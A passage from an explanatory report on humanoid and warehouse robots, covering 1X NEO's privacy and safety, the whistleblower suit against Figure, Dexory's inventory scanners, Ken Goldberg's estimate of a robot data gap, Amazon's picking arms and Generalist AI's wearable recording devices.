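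When 1X began taking orders in October 2025, it said operators would connect only with the owner's approval. Owners would be able to blur people in the image and keep the robot out of chosen rooms. These controls reduce the risk during a session, but guests and children may still be recorded without their consent. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a policy has already learned from it.

People who send videos to Figure's Index choose what to film, but the owner of a 1X NEO has to allow access to the home when a chore needs doing. If the owner refuses, the chore may not get done. Owners who share the most data will probably get the most useful robot, at least at first, so many may accept less privacy than they would otherwise want.

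### Company videos and what a reviewer saw

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal gave the best-known independent account of NEO after trying it at 1X's offices in October 2025. A remote operator controlled the robot for every chore she watched, and it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. Her visit showed that NEO's body could do some housework slowly, but gave no evidence that the robot could do it without an operator.

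That visit was more than a year ago, and 1X has since introduced new hands. Its July 2026 video shows the improved hardware. But a company can film a task many times and publish the best attempt, so a video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds or how much help it needs.

Figure's evidence in its recent dispute with Elon Musk has the same weakness. On November 18, Musk said most humanoid demonstrations were staged and gave the example of a robot that couldn't find an apple after someone moved the table. Five days later, Adcock responded with a video, 41 seconds long, in which a Figure 03 grasps an apple and can still locate it once someone has shifted the table. Adcock said the robot had worked autonomously and without training for that task. The clip addresses Musk's example, but the 420 home attempts are much better evidence of how often Figure's robots succeed.

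### Why a walking robot is harder to make safe

Factories make an ordinary robot arm safe by bolting it to the floor, keeping people out of its reach and installing an emergency stop. Pressing the stop cuts power to the motors, and brakes on the joints hold the arm in place, even if it is holding something heavy.

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If someone cuts the power, it falls, possibly onto that person. When a robot of NEO's weight and height falls, it releases roughly 240 joules, about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five meters. A 60-kilogram robot of the same height would release twice as much. A soft cover would spread the impact but wouldn't remove it.

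It is safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before switching off, but this takes time and requires working sensors, motors and software. If one of those caused the emergency, the robot may not be able to get down safely. Engineers therefore have to add backup systems for balance, which a fixed arm doesn't need.

The limbs are a separate hazard. A robot needs strong, fast joints to lift heavy objects or catch itself when it stumbles, and those joints can also hit or trap a person. Makers can limit the robot's speed and force near people, but this requires the robot to detect people reliably, including a child behind a sofa. Tight limits might also prevent the robot from taking a quick step to stop itself from falling.

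Learned policies make robots harder to test. An ordinary factory arm repeats a known path, so engineers can check the area it will pass through. A learned policy has no fixed path and may react badly to a scene missing from its training data. Dexory's founders have warned that a robot's mistake could kill someone. More data can make such mistakes rarer, but a robot still needs separate limits that work when its policy is wrong.

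Factories can manage many of these risks by keeping people away. At BMW, Figure 02 loaded a welding fixture inside a contained work cell, and Agility's current robots also need barriers. A family can't fence off its kitchen whenever the robot is working. NEO's low weight and soft body are therefore sensible choices, although its claimed ability to lift 70 kilograms still makes it a strong machine.

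### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on November 21, 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also says the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

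Gruendel says he warned that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull," Ngo reported. In the complaint, he also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to The Rundown Robotics.

Gruendel says Figure asked him to prepare a safety roadmap for investors and that executives, including Adcock, pushed to weaken safety measures. He filed the suit two months after the funding round that valued Figure at $39 billion. The case could matter to investors as well as to future users if investors relied on a safety plan that the company then weakened.

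Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit the allegations in court. As of early December 2026, none of the allegations had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics.

A verdict might not settle whether Figure's robots are safe, because the court mainly has to decide why Figure fired Gruendel. It could find that the company punished him for raising concerns without ruling on every technical claim. The case could still make internal test results public. Figure has changed its hardware since the events in the complaint, and says that Figure 03 has soft parts designed to improve safety. Published measurements of how hard the new model can strike a person would be better evidence.

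### A standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long had safety standards for industrial robots, but they mostly rely on a robot being safe once it stops. ISO is now developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability," which must keep balancing to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. The category excludes humanoids on wide, stable bases, which don't fall when the power goes off.

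Such a standard would give makers and customers an agreed way to assess the danger of a fall and decide what a robot should do in an emergency. It could also help a factory manager compare humanoids without relying on each company's definition of "safe." ISO standards are voluntary, but regulators, insurers and large customers often use them to judge whether a company has taken reasonable precautions.

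In 2025, the standard was a working draft, with experts from robot makers including Agility and Boston Dynamics taking part. The draft has to go through committee review and a vote by national standards bodies before ISO can publish it. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, so this one may not be ready until 2028. Until a standard is in force, each maker has to build its safety case from general machinery rules and its own tests.

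The standard will also be of limited help to NEO buyers, because it covers industrial robots. ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, but it was first published in 2014, long before anyone was selling a general-purpose humanoid for the home. Factories train their workers and control who comes near a machine, which is harder in a home with children, pets and visitors. A humanoid that meets an industrial standard could therefore still need further protection before it is safe in a home.

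## Dexory, the warehouse company that says data is missing

Dexory's robot is a tall tower on wheels, with no legs, arms or hands. It drives along warehouse aisles and scans the racks, and Dexory sells the data. The founders therefore know a lot about collecting data in the physical world, but they also benefit if people think such data is scarce.

### From home security to warehouse racks

Andrei Danescu, Oana Jinga and Adrian Negoita founded the company in 2015 as BotsAndUs. Danescu, the chief executive, had been an engineer in the automotive industry, and Negoita leads the technology. Jinga, who runs sales and products, had no experience in robotics. She describes a background in marketing, sales and partnerships at Telefonica and Google in *I’m a female founder with a liberal arts degree* (2026), an opinion piece for Fortune.

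The company took several years to find its market. It began with a home security robot and then turned to scanning shop shelves, according to Dynamo's *Scaling Physical AI to Deliver a Sentient Supply Chain* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Jinga. Its customers' logistics teams later asked for similar checks in their warehouses, according to Dexory's *Our vision and story*. The company, then called BotsAndUs, launched a warehouse robot in January 2022 and changed its name to Dexory that November. Danescu told Lichtenberg that investors and specialists at first doubted the data would be worth anything.

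Dexory's newest robot, from February 2026, scans racks up to 60 feet high, compared with 40 feet for the previous model, according to Forkliftaction's *Dexory launches next-gen AMR and new software feature* (2026).

### One scan, from camera to stock record

A warehouse records what should be in each storage location in a database called the warehouse management system. The database becomes wrong whenever someone puts a pallet in the wrong place or miscounts a delivery. Staff usually find such errors through cycle counts, in which they check a portion of the stock at a time.

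Suppose the database puts a pallet of dishwashers in bay 14, but a driver has left it in bay 16. Going by Dexory's description of its system, a scan would correct the error like this:

1. The robot drives down the aisle by itself, avoiding people and machinery, while its cameras and other sensors record the racks.
2. Software reads the barcodes and radio tags on the goods and measures their size. It identifies the dishwashers in bay 16 and notes that bay 14 is empty.
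3. It places the pallet and the gap on a three-dimensional map. This map is part of DexoryView, the software that keeps a current digital copy of the warehouse.
4. DexoryView compares the map with the database and finds that they disagree about both bays.
5. The result goes to the warehouse management system, and staff can either accept the new location or have someone move the pallet back.

The same pass can catch other problems. A laser sensor counts the layers of goods on a full pallet, and DexoryView flags any pallet that holds more or less than it should according to the customer's records. Another feature checks the images for signs of damage. Dexory says the robot covers up to 10,000 locations an hour. At that speed, it could check a warehouse with 50,000 locations in five hours, so a full count every day is feasible.

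In May 2026, Dexory added software that suggests what to do about the findings. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Dexory Unveils DexoryView Adapt for Warehouse Operations That Act, Not Just Watch* describes this software as a reasoning layer. The robot still doesn't touch the goods.

### What customers say about it

DexoryView's users include the logistics companies GXO, Maersk and DHL, the carmaker Stellantis and GE Appliances. GXO has given some of the clearest evidence that the system works. In March 2025, GXO (2025) announced that a trial at its warehouse in Oosterhout, the Netherlands, had succeeded and that it was expanding its use of the robots in the United States and Europe. A GXO manager said the system had eliminated manual stock checks and cycle counts at the site, according to Automated Warehouse's *Dexory inventory robot passes GXO’s pilot program*.

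Maersk said DexoryView saved dozens of hours a week in finding and fixing stock problems at its warehouse in Kettering, England, according to Retail Systems' *Maersk to expand deployment of Dexory robots across UK and Ireland*. Maersk then planned to extend the system to its other warehouses in the region. But its venture arm had invested in Dexory before the trial, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *A.P. Moller*, so Maersk had a financial interest in Dexory's success.

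The president of DCL Logistics, another customer, says the system frees 16 staff hours a day. At $24 an hour, the lower of the wage figures used above for Digit, those hours are worth about $8,400 over a 22-day month, so DCL would save money on labor alone if its subscription costs less. However, Dexory published the president's statement in its own marketing and presumably picked a satisfied customer.

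Reducing errors may be worth more to Dexory's customers than saving labor. Todd Boone, who runs Dexory's North American business, gives the example of car-parts suppliers, which sometimes charter flights to deliver missing parts because stopping an assembly line would cost more. In Automated Warehouse's *Dexory secures $165M to accelerate global expansion, application of AI*, he says many customers first buy the system to save labor on counting, then expand it mainly to reduce errors.

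### The $280 million includes debt

Dexory raised a $100 million Series C in October 2025, led by the French investment group Eurazeo. It also took on $65 million of debt from Bootstrap Europe, according to *AI robotics startup Dexory raises $165m round backed by Eurazeo and Lakestar* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025). Lichtenberg reports that the company has raised $280 million of total equity, but that figure seems to include the debt. Dexory's own timeline lists the Series C as $165 million, and the rounds on it add up to $279.6 million. Subtracting the $65 million of debt leaves about $215 million, and the equity total is lower still because the $80 million Series B also mixed equity and debt, according to Logistics Matters' *Dexory secures bumper funding* (2024).

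The debt is a modest sign of commercial health, since lenders usually want to see income that can repay them. Dexory's customers pay a monthly subscription with nothing upfront, so the company has to pay for its robots before it earns the money back, much as Agility does with Digit. Dexory's total funding over a decade is about 2 percent of what humanoid startups raised in the first eleven months of 2026.

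### The founders' argument

In the interview with Lichtenberg, Jinga said physical AI was "a thousand percent" behind digital AI because the industry lacks the data to train it. She said a person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's mistake, while a robot's mistake could kill someone. Danescu argued that a demonstration is easy to put together and proves little until the robot has worked at a hundred locations for a year or two. He said the data needed to reach that point is repetitive and boring, and companies have to gather it every day under the same rules.

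Jinga used the percentage for emphasis, not as a measurement. If chatbots scored 100 on some scale, a score a thousand percent lower would be minus 900. But she is right that there is a lag, as the home robots from Figure and 1X show.

Good evidence also supports her explanation for the lag, since data from people made Figure's robots far more successful in its home tests. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates the shortage at 100,000 years of data. But the shortage is only part of the explanation. Brooks's criticism of robot hands would still apply if developers had unlimited recordings, and Jinga herself wrote in September that a lack of talent was one of the biggest challenges for robotics companies.

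### What a shelf scan can teach a robot

Most of the data Dexory collects is not the kind that humanoid makers lack. Its scans show where goods are and, when repeated, how a site changes. A robot learning to pick up a carton also needs examples of the movements involved. Scale AI, which sells training data, labels its robot recordings with the movement and its purpose, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Dexory's robot has no arm, so its scans contain no grasps or hand commands.

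More scanning wouldn't change this. By October 2025, Dexory (2025) had recorded more than half a billion scans of warehouse locations. At the top speed of 10,000 scans an hour, that took at least 50,000 hours, or 5.7 data-years. LingBot-VLA learned to move objects from less than half as many hours of data, but it couldn't have learned this from Dexory's scans.

The table shows how much scans might help a robot that works in the same warehouse.

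| What the robot has to do | How much scans help |
|---|---|
| Find the right pallet | A great deal, if nobody has moved it since the last scan |
| Find an empty location for a pallet | A great deal, with the same condition |
| Plan a route | Somewhat: the map shows racks and aisles, but the robot needs its own sensors to avoid people and forklifts |
| Recognize a damaged pallet | Somewhat, because the images could serve as training examples |
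| Choose where to grip a carton | A little, from its size and visible shape |
| Judge how hard to squeeze, or recover when a carton slips | Not at all |
| Keep its balance while carrying a load | Not at all |

Scans could also help developers simulate warehouses with racks as full and untidy as real ones. The sim-to-real gap in handling would remain, because a scan of a carton doesn't show its weight or how easily it bends.

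Site data may be more useful for keeping a humanoid busy. Digit's cost per hour depends heavily on how much work it has, and a system that tracks where goods are piling up could send the robot there. That would help only with tasks the robot has already learned, since even a perfect map of the warehouse wouldn't make a clumsy robot better at handling cartons.

Danescu calls digitizing the physical world "literally the foundation for physical AI." That is plausible for AI that manages a warehouse, but much less so for AI that controls a robot's hand. Dexory's sales show that companies will pay to know what is on their own shelves. The claim that humanoid makers are short of training data needs separate evidence from training experiments.

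Jinga told Lichtenberg that Dexory had taken off because it offers a "layer of data that no one else has," so talk of a shortage helps its marketing. But the humanoid makers she described are looking for recordings of hands at work, which Dexory's robots don't make, so the company's commercial interest in their shortage is less direct than it first seems. Her account could be right even though it suits her company, and Figure's results support it.

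### Why a good demonstration proves little

Jinga's point about dangerous mistakes explains why Dexory could sell its robot before humanoids were ready. The tower still has to avoid hitting people, but misreading a barcode usually results in a wrong entry that someone can check. A humanoid that misjudges its grip may drop a heavy box on someone. The contrast with chatbots is weaker than it used to be, because AI agents can now delete files or send payments without a person approving each step.

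Developers therefore have to show that such mistakes are rare, and a short demonstration can't do that. A robot that fails once in ten attempts still has a 35 percent chance of completing ten in a row. To be 95 percent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. At 40 totes an hour, that would take 75 hours, or less than two weeks of single shifts.

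The calculation that may make Danescu's year or two seem excessive assumes that conditions stay the same. Over a year, parts wear out, packaging changes, temporary workers arrive for the holidays, and people leave forklifts in the wrong place. Across a hundred sites, floors, lighting and habits also differ. Figure 02's forearm problems emerged over months of work at one BMW plant, and a test at many sites would probably have revealed other problems.

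Neither Figure nor Agility has passed Danescu's test. Figure 02 worked at one plant for less than a year, and Digit has worked for longer but at far fewer than a hundred sites. Dexory should also have to pass it. GXO and Maersk decided to expand after their trials, which suggests that Dexory's robots work reliably, but the number of sites where they have run for two years would be better evidence.

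The test measures reliability, however, and provides little evidence of how fast robots are learning. A robot could repeat one movement at a hundred sites for two years and still be unable to learn another. Figure's tests in 30 homes are better evidence of general ability, even though its robots failed too often for the company to sell them on the basis of those results.

### When repetition helps

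Danescu's case for repetitive data is strongest for the work Dexory does. If a robot scans a rack the same way on Monday and Tuesday, any difference between the scans probably means something moved. If its route or camera settings change between scans, some of the differences will come from the robot. Daily scans also reveal patterns, such as an aisle that fills up every Thursday.

Consistent rules help when collecting data to train a robot to handle objects, but repeating the same task every day may not. AgiBot's consistent instructions seem to have improved its data, but its staff also varied the objects and their positions, and Google's RT-1 experiments also suggested that variety helps. Ten thousand recordings of one carton on one shelf would be boring enough to meet Danescu's standard, but they would teach a robot little about handling a bag of dog food.

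### One job now or many jobs later

GXO uses both kinds of robot. It expanded its use of Dexory's scanners after a successful trial, but its chief executive says its humanoids have yet to earn a return. Its plan to add more of Apptronik's humanoids depends on further successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO hasn't disclosed how much it earns from Dexory's system, but the system replaces a task that staff already did, and GXO knows what that task cost.

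Setting up a scanner is also simpler than teaching a humanoid a job. Boone says Dexory maps a new warehouse, spends a few weeks adjusting the system and usually hands it over in less than a month. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running. But no amount of data will let the scanner unload a truck. A customer might accept a slower start from a humanoid that could scan shelves, unload trucks and pack boxes, and investors are betting on that possibility.

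A narrow robot can also handle goods. Nomagic makes robots that pick items in warehouses, and one of them handles two-piece shoeboxes whose lids tend to fall off. Its chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, told Fortune (2026) that 99.9 percent reliability is "the cost of being allowed in the building." To reach that level, Nomagic puts what Nowicki calls a harness around its AI model, and it expects to need less of the harness as the model improves. Digit makes about one error in 50 while on task, according to Agility's figures. That is 20 times the rate Nowicki considers acceptable, although the two companies may count errors differently.

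Nomagic says its learned model has halved how often people have to step in because of a robot's error, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*. It is hard to tell how much help the robots still need without knowing how often people stepped in before. But robots like these can record grasps, slips and recoveries while customers pay for their work, so Nomagic can collect the handling data that Dexory's scans lack.

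## Ken Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of how much less training data robots have than chatbots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an August editorial in the journal Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large AI model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts investors will wait that long.

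### Reading for 86,000 years

The editorial cites a post by Kevin Black of the robot company Physical Intelligence for the figure and doesn't print the calculation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With some illustrative inputs, the sum goes like this:

1. 15 trillion tokens, at 0.75 words each, make 11.25 trillion words.
2. At 250 words a minute, those words take 45 billion minutes to read.
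3. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a person who never stopped to sleep would finish in about 86,000 years.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which language model robots have to match. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the largest models now use tens of trillions of tokens. Reading 30 trillion would take about 171,000 years. But OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on only about 300 billion, or 1,700 years of reading. A robot model with as much data as GPT-3 would therefore need one-fiftieth as much as the calculation above suggests.

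### Four sources of robot data

Goldberg objects that teleoperation is slow. Eight hours of work gives eight hours of data, he said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). A thousand operators with a thousand robots, working around the clock, would need a century to record 100,000 years of data. Potter adds that only a fraction of the recordings are useful, and that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. But the equipment has become much cheaper. According to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a robotics researcher, a mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost.

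Simulation is fast, and Goldberg agrees that it works for walking, flying and backflips. He thinks it is unreliable for hands because a grasp depends on changing contacts, slight bending of the material and friction from microscopic surface features. These are all hard to measure, so a simulation can look realistic and still get the physics wrong.

A simple example shows how the sim-to-real gap arises. Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram glass between two fingers. Friction has to support the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

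F = mg / 2μ

where m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ measures how well the fingers and the glass grip each other. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, the minimum force is 2.9 newtons, and a policy might learn to press with 3.5. If the real glass is wet and μ is only 0.3, the minimum rises to 4.9 newtons and the glass slips. Position matters too. Glass hardly compresses, so fingers that stop half a millimeter short don't press on it at all. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

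Developers can vary μ during training so that the policy learns a firmer grip, but too firm a grip may break a thin glass. Still, simulation has helped with some handling tasks. Goldberg's Dex-Net project, from about a decade ago, trained a neural network on many simulated grasps and then used it to pick up real objects. 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, an edited Chinese transcript of his talk at the 2026 ICRA robotics conference, describes the project as a combination of data and engineering. Choosing where to grasp a rigid object also involves much less physics than folding cloth.

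Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, roughly a third of the total he is looking for, but he objects that exact hand movements are difficult to recover from two-dimensional video. Figure's success with data from people in its home tests has weakened this objection. However, Figure makes its recordings specifically to train robots, and old YouTube clips may help less.

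Goldberg prefers data from robots already at work, although he sees a problem there too. Factories run thousands of robots around the clock and save little of the data. Most of it would have limited value anyway, because a welding arm makes nearly the same movement all day. A general-purpose robot would record more varied work, but nobody has one yet.

### Earning money while collecting data

Goldberg proposes to get around this by starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task and the surroundings mostly don't, such as sorting packages. Developers would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning methods from geometry and physics that engineers can understand and test one part at a time. A sorting robot of this kind might work as follows:

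1. A trained network looks at a pile of packages and chooses the spot most likely to give a secure grip.
2. Geometry converts that spot into joint angles, and a planner finds a path that avoids obstacles.
3. A conventional controller moves the arm along the path.
4. Sensors check whether the arm is holding the package. If it has dropped one, a person can step in.
5. The robot saves the images and the outcome, and engineers use them to retrain the network.

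Only the first step needs a lot of data. Goldberg told Scallan (2026), in *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, that a geometric model that works in one position also works in another, so engineers don't have to collect new examples each time something moves. Purely learned policies can fail when objects move even slightly, as two models in Kadam and Parsa's survey did.

Goldberg describes a "data flywheel" in which customers pay for a robot's work, and recordings of that work improve the robot until it can take on a related task. His main examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Ambi has since moved on to stacking packages, which requires quite different movements.

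Goldberg co-founded Ambi, and *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the abstract of a talk he gave at New York University, lists him as Ambi's chief scientist, so he is recommending his own company's approach. But 100 million packages are strong evidence that the approach can pay for itself. That is about 520 packages per hour of robot time. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour. If that means three times, they succeed about 99.4 percent of the time. Nomagic's chief executive considers 99.9 percent the minimum for a warehouse robot. Ambi's customers apparently accept less, probably because a person can pick up a dropped package.

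### The count at the end of 2026

Developers have built much larger datasets since the editorial, mainly by recording people instead of robots. Generalist AI, for example, uses wearable devices, and Dyna Robotics uses video of people at work. The table converts the sizes of the new datasets and some older ones into data-years.

| Data | Hours | Data-years | How many times larger 100,000 years is |
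|---|---|---|---|
| π0's robot data (2024) | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 |
| LingBot-VLA's robot data (2026) | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| Ambi's sorting machines, by August 2025 | 193,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
| Newer datasets | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
| | 1 million | 114 | 880 |
| YouTube, by Goldberg's figure | 307 million | 35,000 | 3 |

Even a million hours of data would have to grow almost 900-fold, or double about ten times, to reach 100,000 years. At a steady 10,000 new hours a week, that would take about 1,700 years. At the rate people upload videos to Figure's Index, about 13 years of recordings a day, it would take a little over 20 years. Potter cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that language model datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, ten doublings would take five years.

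Goldberg said a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years "at current data-collection rates." He was warning about teleoperation, and the figure is a poor forecast because the industry has already found faster ways to record data.

### How much an hour of data is worth

The estimate compares hours of reading with hours of recording, but an hour of each contains a very different amount of information. A person reading 250 words a minute reads 20,000 tokens an hour. A robot that records 50 times a second stores 180,000 sets of images and joint positions in that hour. If each set counted as 100 tokens, a million hours would contain 18 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion in the reading calculation, so there would be no gap.

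That would greatly overstate how much useful data the robots have, because each image is nearly identical to the next and a policy would learn nothing new from most of the tokens. But it shows how much the choice of unit matters. By contrast, Yicai reported in June 2026 that the shortage could be as large as 100 million-fold, a thousand times Goldberg's ratio.

Robot hours also differ in how much data they produce. Ambi Robotics trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of work, which the company describes as 17 years. That is about 133 images an hour. A teleoperated robot with one camera recording 50 times a second would produce 20 million images in 111 hours. Ambi's images presumably show a much wider variety of packages, so each image may be more useful for training.

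A bigger uncertainty is whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg thinks they need more. In the ICRA talk, he pointed out that text has one dimension and an image has two, while a humanoid with 25 degrees of freedom in each hand has more than 50, counting the arms. Each additional joint multiplies the number of positions the robot can take, and no dataset could cover them all.

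But useful movements occupy a tiny part of that space. A four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has about two years of data and can pick up a glass. Evolution gave the child a head start that robots don't have. Robots can get a different head start from models trained on text and images, so they need robot data mainly to learn movement and the feel of contact.

The amount needed also depends on the job. Ambi's robots, which only sort packages, manage with a few decades of data, while a robot that does chores in any home may need far more. Figure's robots completed more than half of their chores in unfamiliar homes, even though Index, at its present rate, would collect less than 5 percent of 100,000 years of data in a year. Improving the robots to a level that families would accept could still take much more data than it took to get this far.

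### The debate among roboticists

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate at ICRA in Atlanta on whether data would solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the debate and appeared in the same issue of Science Robotics as his editorial.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Rus said physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but nobody can derive laundry folding or safe work beside a person from first principles. Her laboratory records volunteers as they cook, including where they look and how hard their fingertips press, partly to capture rare events such as an ingredient slipping. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of several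 tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

*Diffusion models in robotics*, a review of robot learning methods, cites other experiments in which the same algorithms became more accurate and robust when researchers trained them on larger and more varied datasets.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling was worried about safety. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," she said. Billard argued that success with language may not carry over to robots, because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Park said knowledge of motion and force can also help researchers decide what data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favored combining the two approaches. In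 his examples, robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could have predicted.

Tedrake's apple-slicing robot is good evidence that robots can learn skills that engineers would find very hard to program. It doesn't refute Kaelbling's argument, because a robot that usually recovers may still fail without warning, and testers can't easily predict when. Her argument is strongest for robots that work near people and weaker for a machine that slices apples behind a barrier.

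The two sides were also closer than the title of the debate suggests. Tedrake expects robotics to need both data and models and says that solving it may take decades. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* says data will win "eventually," though its writer once preferred planning and modular methods, and Goldberg agrees. They differ mainly over what to do until then. A company that has promised robots to a warehouse needs them to work now, so it can't just keep adding demonstrations to see what emerges, as a university laboratory can.

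### What Goldberg said in 2026

Goldberg still uses 100,000 years for language models but has raised his estimate for robots. He told Scallan in September 2026 that robotics had between 10 and 100 years of data, which would mean language models have 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. At ICRA earlier in the year, he had estimated a few years of robot data. He may have been counting different kinds of recordings, since teleoperation alone would give a much lower number.

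He also used the ICRA talk to question how much an advantage in data matters. Tesla has recorded about 9 billion miles of driving, roughly 50 times as much as Waymo, but Waymo often does better on measures such as how frequently a person has to take over. Goldberg attributes this partly to the conventional engineering in Waymo's cars. He concedes that the cars' laser sensors could also explain it, so the comparison can't show how much the engineering contributes, only that having 50 times the data doesn't guarantee a better product.

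Goldberg is similarly skeptical of large task counts. He and about 150 others wrote the paper on Open X-Embodiment, the pooled dataset that AgiBot used for comparison. The dataset covers 160,000 tasks, but the most common words in their descriptions are "pick," "move" and "push," and he says most of the tasks amount to putting one object on top of another. A developer could add thousands of such tasks without making a robot much more versatile.

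His newest proposal relies on language models, which already have their 100,000 years of data. A language model writes a program for the robot instead of controlling it directly, and several AI agents test and improve the program. According to 雷峰网, the result is a chain of steps that engineers can read and check. This would reduce the need for robot recordings, at least for tasks that a program can describe. Contact may remain difficult, as it was for GPT-6 Astra in the peg trials of *RoboICL*.

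### Amazon's robots as a test

Amazon could test Goldberg's remedy on a much larger scale than Ambi. It has more than a million robots, according to Zhong Qingyuan's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's warehouses. Most only transport goods, but a few thousand are arms that handle products or packages. If 3,000 arms worked 16 hours a day, they would record 2,000 data-years every year.

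The clearest result comes from Robin, an arm that picks packages out of a pile. Amazon trained a model on records of Robin's real picks to predict which grasp would succeed. The success rate was 92.28 percent with the conventional strategy and 93.73 percent with the model, which eliminated nearly a fifth of the failures. This is close to what Goldberg recommends, because the model improves one decision within a system that already does useful work.

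Vulcan, an arm that takes products from crowded shelves, shows how much harder the next task can be. From January to March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent. But Amazon's system handed about 19 percent of requests to people before the arm tried, because it couldn't plan how to reach the product. If Vulcan attempted all the others, it completed about 73 percent of all requests. Each failure can send a whole shelf on an extra trip to a human worker. Amazon still plans to expand its use in 2027, which will produce more recordings of difficult picks.

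HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon has a robot model running on 500 machines. A deployment that large shows that Amazon finds the model useful, but only a comparison over time, like the one for Robin, would show that the model gets better by working. Amazon's results for FAR-1, a model for robots that it presented in December 2026, don't provide that comparison. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes a system with 62 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, that recognizes objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. On a test of outlining objects named in words, it scored 58.1, against 54.1 for a specialized model from Meta. A robot needs these abilities, but the test doesn't measure how well a robot handles things.

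Amazon's experience also shows that a data flywheel can stop. In October 2025, the company introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms. By February 25, 2026, Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025). Amazon is keeping the underlying technology, but Blue Jay no longer collects data from real orders.

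The 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 could gather 100,000 years of data in about eight years if each recorded eight hours of useful work a day. But most of them don't work in factories or warehouses, and Agility's Digit, which does, had logged only 7.4 years of data by May.

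## Generalist AI and data from wearable devices

Robots at work produce recordings slowly, so some companies now record people instead. The most confident of them is Generalist AI, a robot software company in San Mateo, California. The November 2025 post that introduced its first large model, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data." The company then had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A year later, Jinga told Fortune that robotics was still limited by data.

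Generalist AI (2026) wrote in an essay on its methods that treating the lack of robot data as a constraint is "not a long-term view." Most developers start from a model already trained on web images and text because they don't have enough physical data to train one from scratch. Generalist calls this a crutch and trained about 99 percent of its second model, GEN-1, from scratch.

Generalist AI profits if people believe its claim, much as Dexory profits from talk of a shortage. It doesn't build robots, so investors are paying for its models and data. In June 2026 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). The investors therefore got a fifth of the company. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) relayed a report of another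 $200 million in August.

### Recording without a robot

Generalist calls its main recording devices "data hands." The newsletter FutureParty quotes a Forbes description of them as strap-on devices, worn on the wrists, that turn a person's hands into pincers like a robot's. Someone who packs boxes while wearing them has to pick up each item roughly as a two-fingered robot would. The recordings then become a robot policy in five steps:

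1. A person puts on the devices and does ordinary work, such as peeling potatoes or threading bolts, in a home, bakery, warehouse or factory.
2. The devices record images of the scene and the movements of the pincers.
3. Software turns the recording into pairs like those from teleoperation, with the pincers' movements in place of motor commands.
4. Engineers pretrain a model on these pairs. It has still never controlled a robot.
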